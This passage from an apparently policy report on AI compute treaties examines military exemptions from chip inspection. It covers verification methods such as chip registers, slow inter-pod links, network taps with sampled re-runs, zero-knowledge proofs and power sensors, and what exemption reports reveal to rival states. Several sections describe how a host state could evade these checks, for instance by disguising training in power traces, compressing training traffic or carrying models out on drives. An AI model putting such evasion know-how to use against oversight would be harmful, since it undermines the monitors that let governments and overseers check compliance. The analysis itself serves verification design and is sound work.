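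For a large training run, 10,000 exempt chips at a known military site could be more useful than a much larger number of smuggled ones. Hidden chips are difficult to use together because they may be scattered among many owners, and a large secret data center needs electricity and staff that could give it away. An exempt site has all its chips in one building, fast links between them and a legal reason to exist. The exemption could therefore matter even if the country is already hiding hundreds of thousands of chips.

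Every regime would also begin with a period in which inspectors had not yet found all the chips. Scher and colleagues use the formula to decide how quickly inspectors must find clusters of each size. 1,000 H100s computing with 8-bit numbers would take 11.7 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors should be monitoring all clusters above that size by day 10. The same run would take 117 days on 100 H100s, and the deadline is day 100. On 16 H100s it would take two years, which is also the deadline for finding all clusters of that size.

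This is a sensible way to decide what to look for first, but it doesn't work for the largest sites. A data center with 100,000 H100s could finish the banned run in less than three hours, before inspectors could start work. The draft relies on governments knowing where these sites are before the agreement takes effect, which is realistic because such large sites are hard to hide.

### Plan A

The US-Chinese deal in *Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes a different approach from the earlier calculations, which may seem to rule out any agreement that can't find almost every chip. The two governments reach the deal in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. The goal is to track 98.5% of chips at audited data centers called "whitesites", according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

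The other 1.5% are chips that might escape tracking rather than chips exempted by agreement, but they could do just as much training. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% is 600,000, enough for a 5 × 10²⁶ run in 19 days. The numbers would be larger by 2029. The plan's supplement on covert projects, as a reader quoted it in an online discussion, estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes a competent effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for the same run in about eight days.

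A member of the project replied that this figure doesn't account for the chance that someone would detect the chips later. They also explained that the plan restricts improvements in training methods but allows declared computing to grow because new methods spread to secret projects, especially when all research is public, and chips don't. As declared computing grows, a secret project with a fixed number of chips would fall further behind the declared ones each year.

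This performance effect makes some hidden computing tolerable as long as the declared projects can keep advancing. It would not help under MIRI's draft, which limits everyone to 10²⁴ FLOP, because 600,000 hidden chips could pass that limit in under an hour. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, also warns that governments could quickly redirect the additional declared computing, which he calls "dry tinder", to dangerous research if the deal collapsed.

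The plan also depends on how long governments can keep track of chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* reports that it assumes about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible, and one or two years to develop the verification technology. The chips in the missing 1.5% could already carry out very large runs, so the ten years are not an estimate of how long they would take to become dangerous. If the period began with the 2029 deal, it would end in 2039, a year before the scenario's date for superintelligence. Reaching the deal a few years late could therefore make a large difference.

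The plan's general aims leave little room for secret military computing. Astral Codex Ten describes the plan's chip rules as a way for both China and the United States to know where all the chips are. A critical essay also called *AI 2040* describes detailed measures to make all use of computing visible to governments. Taken literally, both descriptions include the armed forces, but neither specifies whether a military data center could receive lighter inspections than a commercial one. If the two governments exempted another 1% of chips for military use, the unchecked share could rise from 1.5% to 2.5%, and the additional chips would be in data centers built for large jobs.

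## How can an exempt site be kept from being used to cheat?

Inspectors can limit what an exempt site is able to do without learning what it does. The number of chips at a data center, together with its power supply, gates and cables, determines how large a training run it could complete or join. A host can let inspectors check these features while keeping its models, data and code private. But the checks show only what is possible at a site, so they give much more assurance when the site is too small or too poorly connected for a violation than when a violation is possible there.

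### Counting and sealing the chips

Counting the chips comes first because the other calculations depend on it. Besides the visits and cameras described earlier, Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample of chips against a register of identifiers and putting tamper-evident seals on the equipment. Jointly monitored gates would show whether any chips had entered or left the site. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected the register and the counts to be feasible within a year and the gates within two, while tamper-evident chips could take up to five.

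An accurate chip count shows the most work a site can do in a given time, regardless of what its owner claims. It also shows a rival how much computing power a military has there and which chips it uses. Cameras could reveal more, such as who works there, so the host would probably insist that they show only the racks.

If the host refuses a single visit, custody records provide a rougher count. Manufacturers, shippers and buyers document each transfer of a chip, and the inspectorate adds up the chips sent to the exempt site. This works better for new chips than for old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner, and some could be at an exempt site without appearing in its total.

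### Separate buildings

Just as Scher and Thiergart would keep ordinary AI data centers off sensitive military sites, exempt work should stay out of monitored buildings.

Suppose a cloud company runs a classified project in one locked room of a large data center. Inspectors who notice a new cable, a delivery of servers or a rise in power use can't tell whether it belongs to the locked room or to the monitored halls. Staff could also move chips between the two without passing a gate. If the classified project were in a separate building, it would have its own meter, gate and cable, and the inspectorate could treat everything next door as fully open to inspection.

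Keeping exempt computing in separate buildings requires no new technology and reveals little beyond the site's existence. The host bears most of the burden. A military that rents commercial computing would have to rent whole buildings, and could not use spare chips in the next hall when it needed more. It might also object that a building reserved for secret work is an obvious target.

### Slow links between groups of chips

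A somewhat more intrusive check uses the slow links mentioned earlier, which let a group of chips serve a finished model but not join a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart calculate how slow the link should be for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on groups, or pods, of 128 H100 chips. Each pod processed a batch of data in about 6.2 seconds and then had to send and receive about 812 gigabytes of corrections to the model, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod that serves the model to users needs only about 85 kilobytes a second, which is 1.5 million times less.

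Someone trying to evade the limit would use training methods that send less data. Researchers have found ways to exchange corrections about 100 times less often and to compress them about a hundredfold. If both reductions apply at once, which Scher and Thiergart treat as a rough assumption, training needs 13.1 megabytes a second, or about 150 times what a serving pod needs, down from 1.5 million times. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, or one megabit. This would slow even the training run that uses these methods about a hundredfold, and still leave a serving pod slightly more than it needs.

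Inspectors would have to see the cables and switches, but not the model, data or code. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in under two years, mostly by adapting existing technology. There are some practical difficulties:

- Loading Llama into a pod through the slow link would take about 75 days, so the host would need a fast link at set times, perhaps once every 48 hours.
- Images and video might not fit through a link designed for text.
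- The host could restore the fast wiring quickly if it left the treaty, and inspectors would need cameras or repeated visits to notice if it did so secretly.
- Developers may come to spend most of their computing on generating training material with existing models, which pods can do without fast links.

Pod size matters as much as link speed, because a pod can train a model by itself. At 50% utilization, 128 H100s would complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about six months and a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about five years. Pods of 128 could therefore work for a treaty that bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would need pods of about 16 H100s, which could still serve a model of Llama's size but less efficiently.

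### Limiting what leaves the site

A host could train a forbidden model at the exempt site and use it somewhere else. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor the outside cables and make sure the host had no other way to send out a file as large as the model. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that shielding, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections could limit hidden communication to a few kilobits a second, for less than 1% of the cost of the computers. At five kilobits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The estimate is based on three weeks of research into a proposed defense, so it is too early for a military to rely on it.

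A link too slow for joint training may still be more than fast enough to send out a finished model, because training requires a great many exchanges and the model has to be sent only once. If a site had 39 pods, each with a one-megabit-per-second link to the outside, together they could send out a 70-billion-parameter model in about four hours.

How much this check would disrupt the host depends on the site's purpose. A research laboratory may be able to work with almost no outside connection, but a command center has to send intelligence to hundreds of units. Its government would be very unlikely to let a rival monitor that connection, because the volume and timing of messages could show when an operation was starting. Guards would also have to search people for storage drives. Even if the site were perfectly contained, its owner could still use the forbidden model inside it.

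### Recording the work and re-running samples

Boundary checks cannot show that a large, well-connected site is obeying a limit on training. Somebody has to check what the computers are running, and letting inspectors into the building wouldn't be enough. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

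The most detailed recent design for such tools comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper. It separates recording the evidence from examining it:

1. Devices on the cables, called network taps, copy the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. They calculate a hash of each piece, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data and doesn't reveal what the data was. Only the hashes go to the inspectorate.
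2. The host keeps the data itself, or a way to reproduce it, with a list of what it claims the chips were doing.
3. Later, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random. The host must enter the matching data into a sealed cluster of computers on its own premises, and cannot substitute other data because the hashes wouldn't match.
4. The sealed cluster re-runs the work, compares the result with the record and checks whether the rules allow it.
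5. The inspectorate normally receives only a minimal verdict.

Older versions of this idea require a data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a "tall order". Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same advanced chip. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's design instead puts at least three separate computers in the sealed cluster: one trusted by the host, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and nothing leaves until their answers agree.

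The inspectorate can check very little of the work and still learn a lot. If a fraction *p* of the work breaks the rules and inspectors check *n* random samples, their chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Inspectors who check 300 random samples of a site's work have a 95% chance of catching violations that make up 1% of it. For violations that make up 0.1%, they need about 3,000 samples for the same chance. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the site. On 5,000 H100s, for example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 4.6 days, or about 1.3% of a year's chip time. If inspectors could examine 300 randomly chosen moments of chip time from that year, they would have about a 98% chance of landing on the run.

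But this works only if the record includes everything the chips did. Training inside a pod may leave little trace on the pod's outside link, so inspectors would need to monitor larger groups of chips or tap the much faster internal cables. Cankaya also suggests running timed tests of what the chips hold in memory and comparing the recorded work with what the hardware could have done in the time. The re-run must also match the original exactly, or a host could blame every discrepancy on rounding. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the host logs details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests it processed at once.

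A defense ministry would also worry because its classified data would pass through a computer supplied by its rival. The sealed cluster's only outside connections are links that both sides control, but even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged computer could leak one bit by disagreeing with the others, so Cankaya would have the parties agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using existing kinds of components and preferably for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. The proposal is still a draft, in which Cankaya invites engineers to find mistakes, and some essential parts don't exist in the form the system needs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the recording device.

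*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) takes a similar approach for companies' customers. Its system, AFTUNE, records hashes at intervals inside a model and re-runs small sections in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. This suits a customer who trusts the chip's manufacturer, but a rival government may not trust it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that such environments still need research before regulators could rely on them to check AI work, mainly because the versions on AI chips do not yet protect jobs spread over many GPUs.

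### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would be close to ideal for a military. The host would produce a mathematical proof that a certain computation gave a certain result, and the inspectorate could check the proof without learning the private data behind it. The host would not have to put its data into anyone else's computer.

The drawback is that the proofs take a lot of computing to make. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model through about 2,000 pieces of text. Random sampling reduces the burden because only some requests need proofs. In Cankaya's example of a company with 200,000 GPUs, 100 of them could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs were valid, the inspectorate could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of that day's requests had broken the rules.

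These figures are for serving a fairly small model, and a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance. Most zero-knowledge proof systems also reveal the model's design, though not its weights, and can't easily reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips. Cankaya therefore treats them as a second choice until they improve.

### A sensor on each chip

Another method requires inspectors to see the content only at the beginning. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors watch while chips do an approved job, record the electrical pattern, and then leave sensors to check that later work produces the same pattern. The pattern probably depends little on the subject of the work, so a model answering questions about sports should produce much the same pattern as it would answering questions about cybersecurity. A military could therefore use harmless data during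 the recording and bring in the classified data after the inspectors leave.

The newest test of this idea is encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while the chip served a small model and while it was idle. A detector trained only on these recordings caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in permitted work, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

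The weak point is the recordings that the detector learns from. If the host secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the detector can learn to accept training and fail to flag it later. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and later run some known training to check that the detector still flags it. They would also need several visits, because a detector based on a single session's recording wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

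An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's test, harmless work unrelated to AI set off the alarm almost continuously. A military would therefore need a new recording whenever it introduced a new kind of work, and inspectors might have to visit more often than it would like. The test also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and didn't include the disguise that had most reduced detection in earlier studies. The results justify a larger trial, preferably on many chips and against a team trying to defeat the method.

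### Which layers work when the site is closed?

Baker and colleagues intend their six layers of verification to be largely independent, so that any one, if fully implemented, could verify compliance without the others. But closing a site to inspectors weakens several layers at once.

| Layer | How it normally works | What remains if inspectors cannot enter |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | The logs, if the host releases them and the inspectorate trusts the chips |
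| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | A tap on the site's outside cable |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and other instruments check that the declared work accounts for the total | A meter on the site's power supply |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | The whole layer, if staff can reach the inspectorate safely |
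| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Interviews elsewhere, if the host makes staff available |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect information by their own means | The whole layer, since it needs no permission |

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are thus the main layers left. Custody records, which are not one of the six layers, also remain useful because most of their information comes from outside the site. They can show how many chips went in, and a whistleblower may be able to say what they were used for.

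However, whistleblowers are hard to find at a military site. The staff may be small and selected by the government for loyalty, and telling a foreigner about the work would normally be a serious crime. Baker and colleagues favor narrow, non-public reporting channels. A treaty could require each member to let staff at exempt sites tell the inspectorate that a forbidden run had taken place, without disclosing anything else. Intelligence agencies may also be unable to show other governments their evidence without exposing its source.

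Most existing proposals would work less well at a site closed to inspectors. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven rely on on-site inspectors, and only three include re-running declared work.

### A 5,000-chip military site

Suppose a military has an exempt site with 5,000 H100s and lets inspectors go only as far as the perimeter. They may search deliveries at the gate, put a meter on the power supply and limit the speed of the site's only data cable. They have never been inside, so their chip count comes from custody records. At 50% utilization, the site could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 4.6 days, 10²⁵ in 46 days, 10²⁶ in about 15 months and 5 × 10²⁶ in a little over six years.

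The power meter provides a rough check on the chip count. By Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, 5,000 H100s need about 5 megawatts, so a steady draw of 10 megawatts would suggest that the site had many more chips than the records show. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that satellites reliably detect data centers only above about 10 megawatts, so inspectors might miss a secret site the size of this one.

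The meter is much less useful for measuring how much computing takes place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's maximum output in its declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a simpler format that the chip processes faster. With the most additional checks, including re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. But the host in this example doesn't allow re-running. Even if it did and the result held for H100s, 0.059 of the site's capacity could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 39 days.

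Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work is under way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the power use of a whole data center. Its power traces come from a model rather than a real site, and detecting training wouldn't establish whether the run exceeded the limit.

From the perimeter, the inspectors could be reasonably confident that:

- the site had not completed a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its own within six years;
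- nobody had delivered or removed large numbers of chips through the gate since monitoring began;
- the site had not taken a significant part in a large training run elsewhere, provided that the cable was slow enough and there was no hidden link.

They could not rule out that:

- the site had completed a run of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP;
- it held some chips that had arrived before monitoring began and were missing from the records;
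- its staff had retrained an existing model, or were running a dangerous one;
- researchers there had developed better training methods for use elsewhere;
- someone had carried a finished model out on a small drive.

Perimeter access might be enough for a treaty that bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, if members expect a whistleblower or an intelligence agency to expose a violation within a year. It would do almost nothing to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

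The host could make cheating much harder by admitting inspectors once, before any secret work begins. The inspectors could count the chips, divide them into 39 pods of 128 with slow links between pods, and seal the wiring. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about five years instead of 46 days. The inspection would reveal the host's hardware and wiring but nothing about its work. The host would still have to accept a camera on the switches or an occasional visit to check the seals.

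## What does the pattern of exemptions reveal to outside observers?

An exemption hides what the chips are doing, but other governments can still learn from its size, timing and location. If they know how much computing power a country has declared and how much of it inspectors can check, they can find the exempt amount by subtracting the second from the first. The country can't easily keep either number from the inspectorate, which needs both for compute accounting.

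Suppose a country has 1,000,000 declared chips, all H100s, and the total stays the same all year. Inspectors can check 970,000 of them in January and 958,000 in July. A rival that sees these figures can work out that the number of exempt chips rose from 30,000 to 42,000, or from 3% to 4.2% of the total, and that exempt computing capacity grew by 40% in six months.

The rival can also calculate that, at 50% utilization, 30,000 exempt H100s would take almost 13 months to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while 42,000 would take nine. The country has therefore passed the earlier limit of about 31,600 chips, the number needed to finish such a run within a year. The extra 12,000 chips need about 12 megawatts, so the rival's analysts know roughly how large an expansion to look for.

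Growth of 40% in the number of exempt chips might still be unremarkable, because in the AI 2027 forecast cited earlier, the world's stock of AI chips grows by about half every six months. If this country's total had grown at that rate, its exempt share would have fallen slightly. Observers can therefore judge a government's priorities better from the exempt share, and the danger better from the number of exempt chips.

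### Subtracting one report from the next

Observers can also work out how many exempt chips a single agency has by comparing successive reports, a technique called differencing. Suppose a country publishes one total for all its exempt users, and the total rises from 30,000 to 38,000 chips in the month when the navy receives its exemption. If nothing else changed, the navy has 8,000 exempt chips, even though the country never published that figure.

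The United States has argued for decades about whether to publish a similar figure, its total spending on intelligence. Congress and the executive branch kept the total secret from the late 1940s. Supporters of secrecy feared that a large year-to-year change would alert hostile parties to new programs or cutbacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*. They also thought it would be practically impossible to disclose only the total, because the government would have to explain what the figure included.

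The CIA first released a budget total in October 1997, in a one-sentence legal filing that gave the year's figure as $26.6 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the agency's director, George Tenet, promised "a firm line at the top line" and no breakdown. The government released the 1998 figure and then stopped. According to the History News Network, Tenet told a federal court in April 2003 that publishing the total would cause "serious damage" because foreign governments and terrorists wanted to calculate American strengths and weaknesses.

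The lawsuits of that period also dealt with differencing. The government had published the totals for the two years before 1999, and a court upheld its refusal to release the 1999 total. Someone who later sued for the 2002 total argued that this figure, unlike the 1999 one, could not reveal a trend, because the government had not published the totals for the three years before or the year after.

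In 2007, Congress passed a law that requires disclosure of the National Intelligence Program's total budget within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Outsiders now routinely calculate the trend. For example, ExecutiveGov's *ODNI, DOD Disclose FY24 Appropriated Budget for Intel Programs* reports a 6.7% increase for 2024, from $71.7 billion to $76.5 billion.

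Rivals' news agencies report the trend too. On April 21, 2026, the United States published its $50.0 billion request for military intelligence in fiscal year 2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gave no other figures and said that releasing this one "does not jeopardize any classified activities." A day later, Malay Mail (2026) carried a report from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, that described the request as a 49% increase from $33.6 billion.

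The Russian government knew that American military intelligence wanted another $16.4 billion, but not whether the money would pay for satellites, software or salaries. An expert in one of the earlier lawsuits had argued that nobody could work out the parts from the total. A count of exempt chips would reveal more, because anyone can calculate the maximum output of 12,000 extra H100s.

The fear that one disclosure would force others has not come true so far. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a single total of $81.9 billion and rules out releasing other classified budget figures. It is harder to judge whether publication has caused the damage Tenet predicted, since the evidence would probably be secret too. But the Department of War's willingness to publish suggests it no longer expects much harm.

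### Location, timing, power and purpose

A register of exempt sites would show a rival where to look. A cluster beside a submarine base probably belongs to the navy, for instance. Harack and colleagues describe a partial solution in which special hardware monitors the chips closely while making them impossible to locate accurately.

Disclosing a site's location reveals more when the site is small, because large sites are easier to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that about 10,000 H100-equivalents need cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. A rival may therefore already know about a site with 30,000 chips but could easily miss one with 1,000 unless a register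 listed it. The case for keeping locations confidential is stronger for small sites, which are also usually less dangerous.

Satellite images can also show the transmission lines that supply a large site. Some other industries use comparable amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has secretly converted one into a data center.

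The timing of exempt computing can reveal a military plan. If a military's exempt chip-hours doubled in the week before each of two naval operations, a rival would watch for a third doubling as a sign of another operation. A request for a new exemption can also reveal which data center matters to the armed forces. If a rival had watched five data centers being built, a government request to exempt one of them could show which one that was.

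A power company could make a reasonable guess from an exempt customer's electricity use about whether it was doing training or inference, even if the company knew nothing about AI models. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load that keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. That load can also drop within seconds toward the level of an idle site and recover just as quickly. The load from inference varies less predictably.

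A faster power meter reveals more because a large training run alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and its power use rises and falls with that cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a detector that follows the cycle even when its speed drifts. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. An operator could hide many of the five-minute periods by greatly varying the amount of work in each cycle, but the detector still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs over a day. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

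The detector needs at least two readings a second, so a host could conceal the type of work by offering hourly averages. These would hide the cycle but still give a rough idea of the site's size. But the inspectorate would also lose its evidence of forbidden training. Mixing in other work has the same drawback. Scher and Thiergart warn that power-hungry work unrelated to AI could make readings for a whole data center useless for verification.

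The stated reason for an exemption may reveal even more than meter readings. If a country has twenty exempt sites and lists only one under "weapons design", a rival knows what that site is for and can track its growth from the category's total. A broader label such as "national security" reveals less. Companies that report exempt work by category must also choose how specific to make the categories, although they are protecting customers rather than military plans.

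### What outsiders can already see

A country gives up less by declaring a site that is already publicly known, and public knowledge of data centers has grown quickly. The research group Epoch AI began its public database in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It now has 99 sites, which together can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computers.

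Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of global AI computing on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Even the low end is twice the share covered a year earlier.

Researchers find a data center through news reports, company announcements or satellite images, and look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they estimate the power available to the computers, and then the number of chips. At a Google data center in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit.

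Estimates are not always that accurate. Epoch AI expects its estimate of the power available to a site's computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. For a site with 30,000 H100s, that is a range of roughly 21,000 to 42,000, even if the researchers know which chips the site uses. The exempt cluster in the earlier example could therefore have grown by 40% without this being clear from one estimate alone. Comparing images from January and July might reveal new cooling equipment, but the official figures would show exactly how much the cluster had grown.

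Because of the same uncertainty, analysts cannot find a small exempt share by subtracting monitored chips from a satellite estimate of the national total. A 5% error in the total would be larger than the 3% exempt share they were looking for. Satellite estimates are more useful when exempt chips have their own building, as recommended in the earlier discussion of inspections, because analysts can then measure that building directly.

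Outsiders also see some countries better than others. Epoch AI's database is mostly American, partly because many US local governments put permits online. Chinese substations are often roofed, which makes them harder to recognize from above. Outsiders can still estimate the capacity of some Chinese data centers. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

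A building's size does not show who is using it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users of one large site in Georgia. Epoch AI acknowledges that computing rental agreements are often secret. Its data also misses many sites below 100 megawatts. A military site would rarely have the press releases and public permits that help researchers find commercial ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sensibly treats imagery as one of several verification methods for future AI agreements.

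### Who owns the computers, and who uses them?

Outside observers can also examine ownership records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems and reports that the share of computing power owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose to about 80%, and the rest had mixed ownership.

Military use could be higher or lower than this 15%. Most university computers have nothing to do with the armed forces, but a defense ministry can rent commercial ones. The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues probably found government systems more easily than private ones, so the public share may have been even lower. Secret systems are presumably missing from the data.

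Knowing how much of a country's AI computing the government owns helps observers interpret a large exemption. Suppose a government owned 15% of its country's AI computing, all of it military, and claimed an exemption for 25%. At least 10% of the country's AI computing would have to be both exempt and privately owned. A rival would have good reason to look more closely at commercial data centers, and companies that had never done military work might attract suspicion.

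A government that rents computing also reveals information to its provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined the records that cloud companies kept for billing and maintenance. They concluded that these records could probably identify a large training run or inference job and estimate how much computing it used, without anyone reading the customer's code or data. The main evidence was:

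- the number and type of chips a customer rented, and for how long;
- power use, and the amount of data passing between machines;
- how busy each chip was, which some providers recorded.

If a ministry rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the provider could work out from the invoice that the ministry had enough compute for a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the treaty exempted the work from inspection.

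Identifying the type of work is less certain. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, but it learned from examples more uniform than real customers' work. They thought a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator, and that a customer could disguise its work or split it among several providers. Their 2024 findings were about domestic regulation rather than espionage, but a foreign intelligence service that obtained the billing records could use them in the same way. Exempting a workload from inspection would therefore not protect it unless the provider's records were secure too.

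### Why the exempt share can mislead

Some exempt chips may not be doing sensitive work. A cautious ministry might request 42,000 exempt chips when it needs only 20,000, because asking for more later would attract attention. It might also run payroll software in an exempt building to avoid separating it from classified work. If all of a country's sensitive work takes place at exempt sites, the exempt share of its chips is an upper bound on the share doing that work.

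Sensitive work can also run at monitored sites. An army might use a commercial cloud for logistics because it considers the work too ordinary to exempt. If every exempt chip does sensitive work and some monitored chips do too, the exempt share is a lower bound on the sensitive share. If some exempt chips also do ordinary work, it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. For example, if a state reports 42,000 exempt chips and only 20,000 of them do sensitive work, the reported figure understates the sensitive total when another 30,000 sensitive chips are at monitored sites, but overstates it when only 5,000 are. An outsider who saw only the reported figure couldn't tell these cases apart.

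Power readings also leave an exempt site's chip count uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An exempt site that uses 21 megawatts might therefore have room for about 26,000 to 35,000 H100s.

Changes over time can mislead too. The exempt total might rise because a hospital joined the scheme, or because a military replaced old chips with faster ones and the total is measured in H100-equivalents. In the earlier example, the country's overall total stayed the same, so the country could have produced the whole increase in exempt chips by moving 12,000 existing chips out of monitoring.

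None of these figures can show whether the exempt chips obey the rules. A country could obey or break a training limit whether its exempt share was small or large. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly argues that broad measures, such as the proportion of computing that goes to training, would not be enough to catch secret AI development. More generally, Harack and colleagues say that a state can easily prove that it has something but has a much harder time proving that it does not. The host could easily show its rival 42,000 chips, but proving that none of them had trained a forbidden model would be much harder.

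### Can a country report less?

A treaty could make exemptions less revealing by changing how members report them. The table applies several methods to the country that had 30,000 exempt chips in January and 42,000 in July.

| Method | What observers see for January | What they see for July |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | 30,000 | 42,000 |
| Fixed quota of 50,000, always claimed in full | 50,000 | 50,000 |
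| Bands of 25,000 | 25,000 to 50,000 | 25,000 to 50,000 |
| One-year delay | Nothing until the following January | Nothing until the following July |
| Report to the inspectorate alone | Whether the number is within the limit | Whether the number is within the limit |
| Random noise, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points | Usually a share between 0.2% and 5.8% | Usually a share between 1.4% and 7.0% |

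#### Fixed quotas

A rival learns the least under a fixed quota. Every member claims the same number of exempt chips, whatever its needs, so the claim reveals nothing about its military. If the quota has to fall as training methods improve, every member makes the same cut, though a government that strongly objects may still reveal how many chips it needs.

This works only if members use their full quota. If a military needs 10,000 exempt chips and the quota is 30,000, satellites or power meters could show that its site is too small for 30,000. The military could add 20,000 H100s for about $625 million, at the 2025 price cited earlier, and use them for weather forecasting or other ordinary work. But inspectors couldn't check that work.

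A quota therefore increases the amount of unverified computing, since members that would have claimed no exemption now claim one. This does little harm if the quota is too small to allow a violation. The quota of 50,000 in the table is above the safe maximum of about 31,600, but a quota of 30,000 would be just low enough if no country also had hidden chips.

#### Broad bands

Reporting chip counts in bands adds no expense and hides small changes, but a change that crosses a boundary can look larger than it is. A country that went from 49,000 chips to 51,000 would move out of the 25,000–50,000 band into the next one, and a nervous rival might assume that the number had doubled. Repeated reports would also show when the country crossed the boundary, revealing its approximate chip count at that time.

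The table's bands also group 30,000 with 42,000, although only 30,000 is safe in this example. Negotiators could avoid this by placing a boundary at the safe maximum of 31,600 exempt chips. Members would then report only whether they were above or below it, which is what a rival most needs to know.

#### Delayed reports

The US intelligence budget shows that delayed totals can satisfy a public demand for information. But a delay is dangerous if a rival needs the report as a warning. With 42,000 H100s, a developer could finish a nine-month run three months before the rival received a report delayed by a year. The same chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 hours, so even a daily report might come too late.

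Harack and colleagues note that nuclear inspections face a similar problem. The less time a country would need to build a weapon, the more often inspectors have to check. A compute treaty could set the timing of reports in the same way, and the figures could go to the public later than to the inspectorate.

#### Reports to the inspectorate alone

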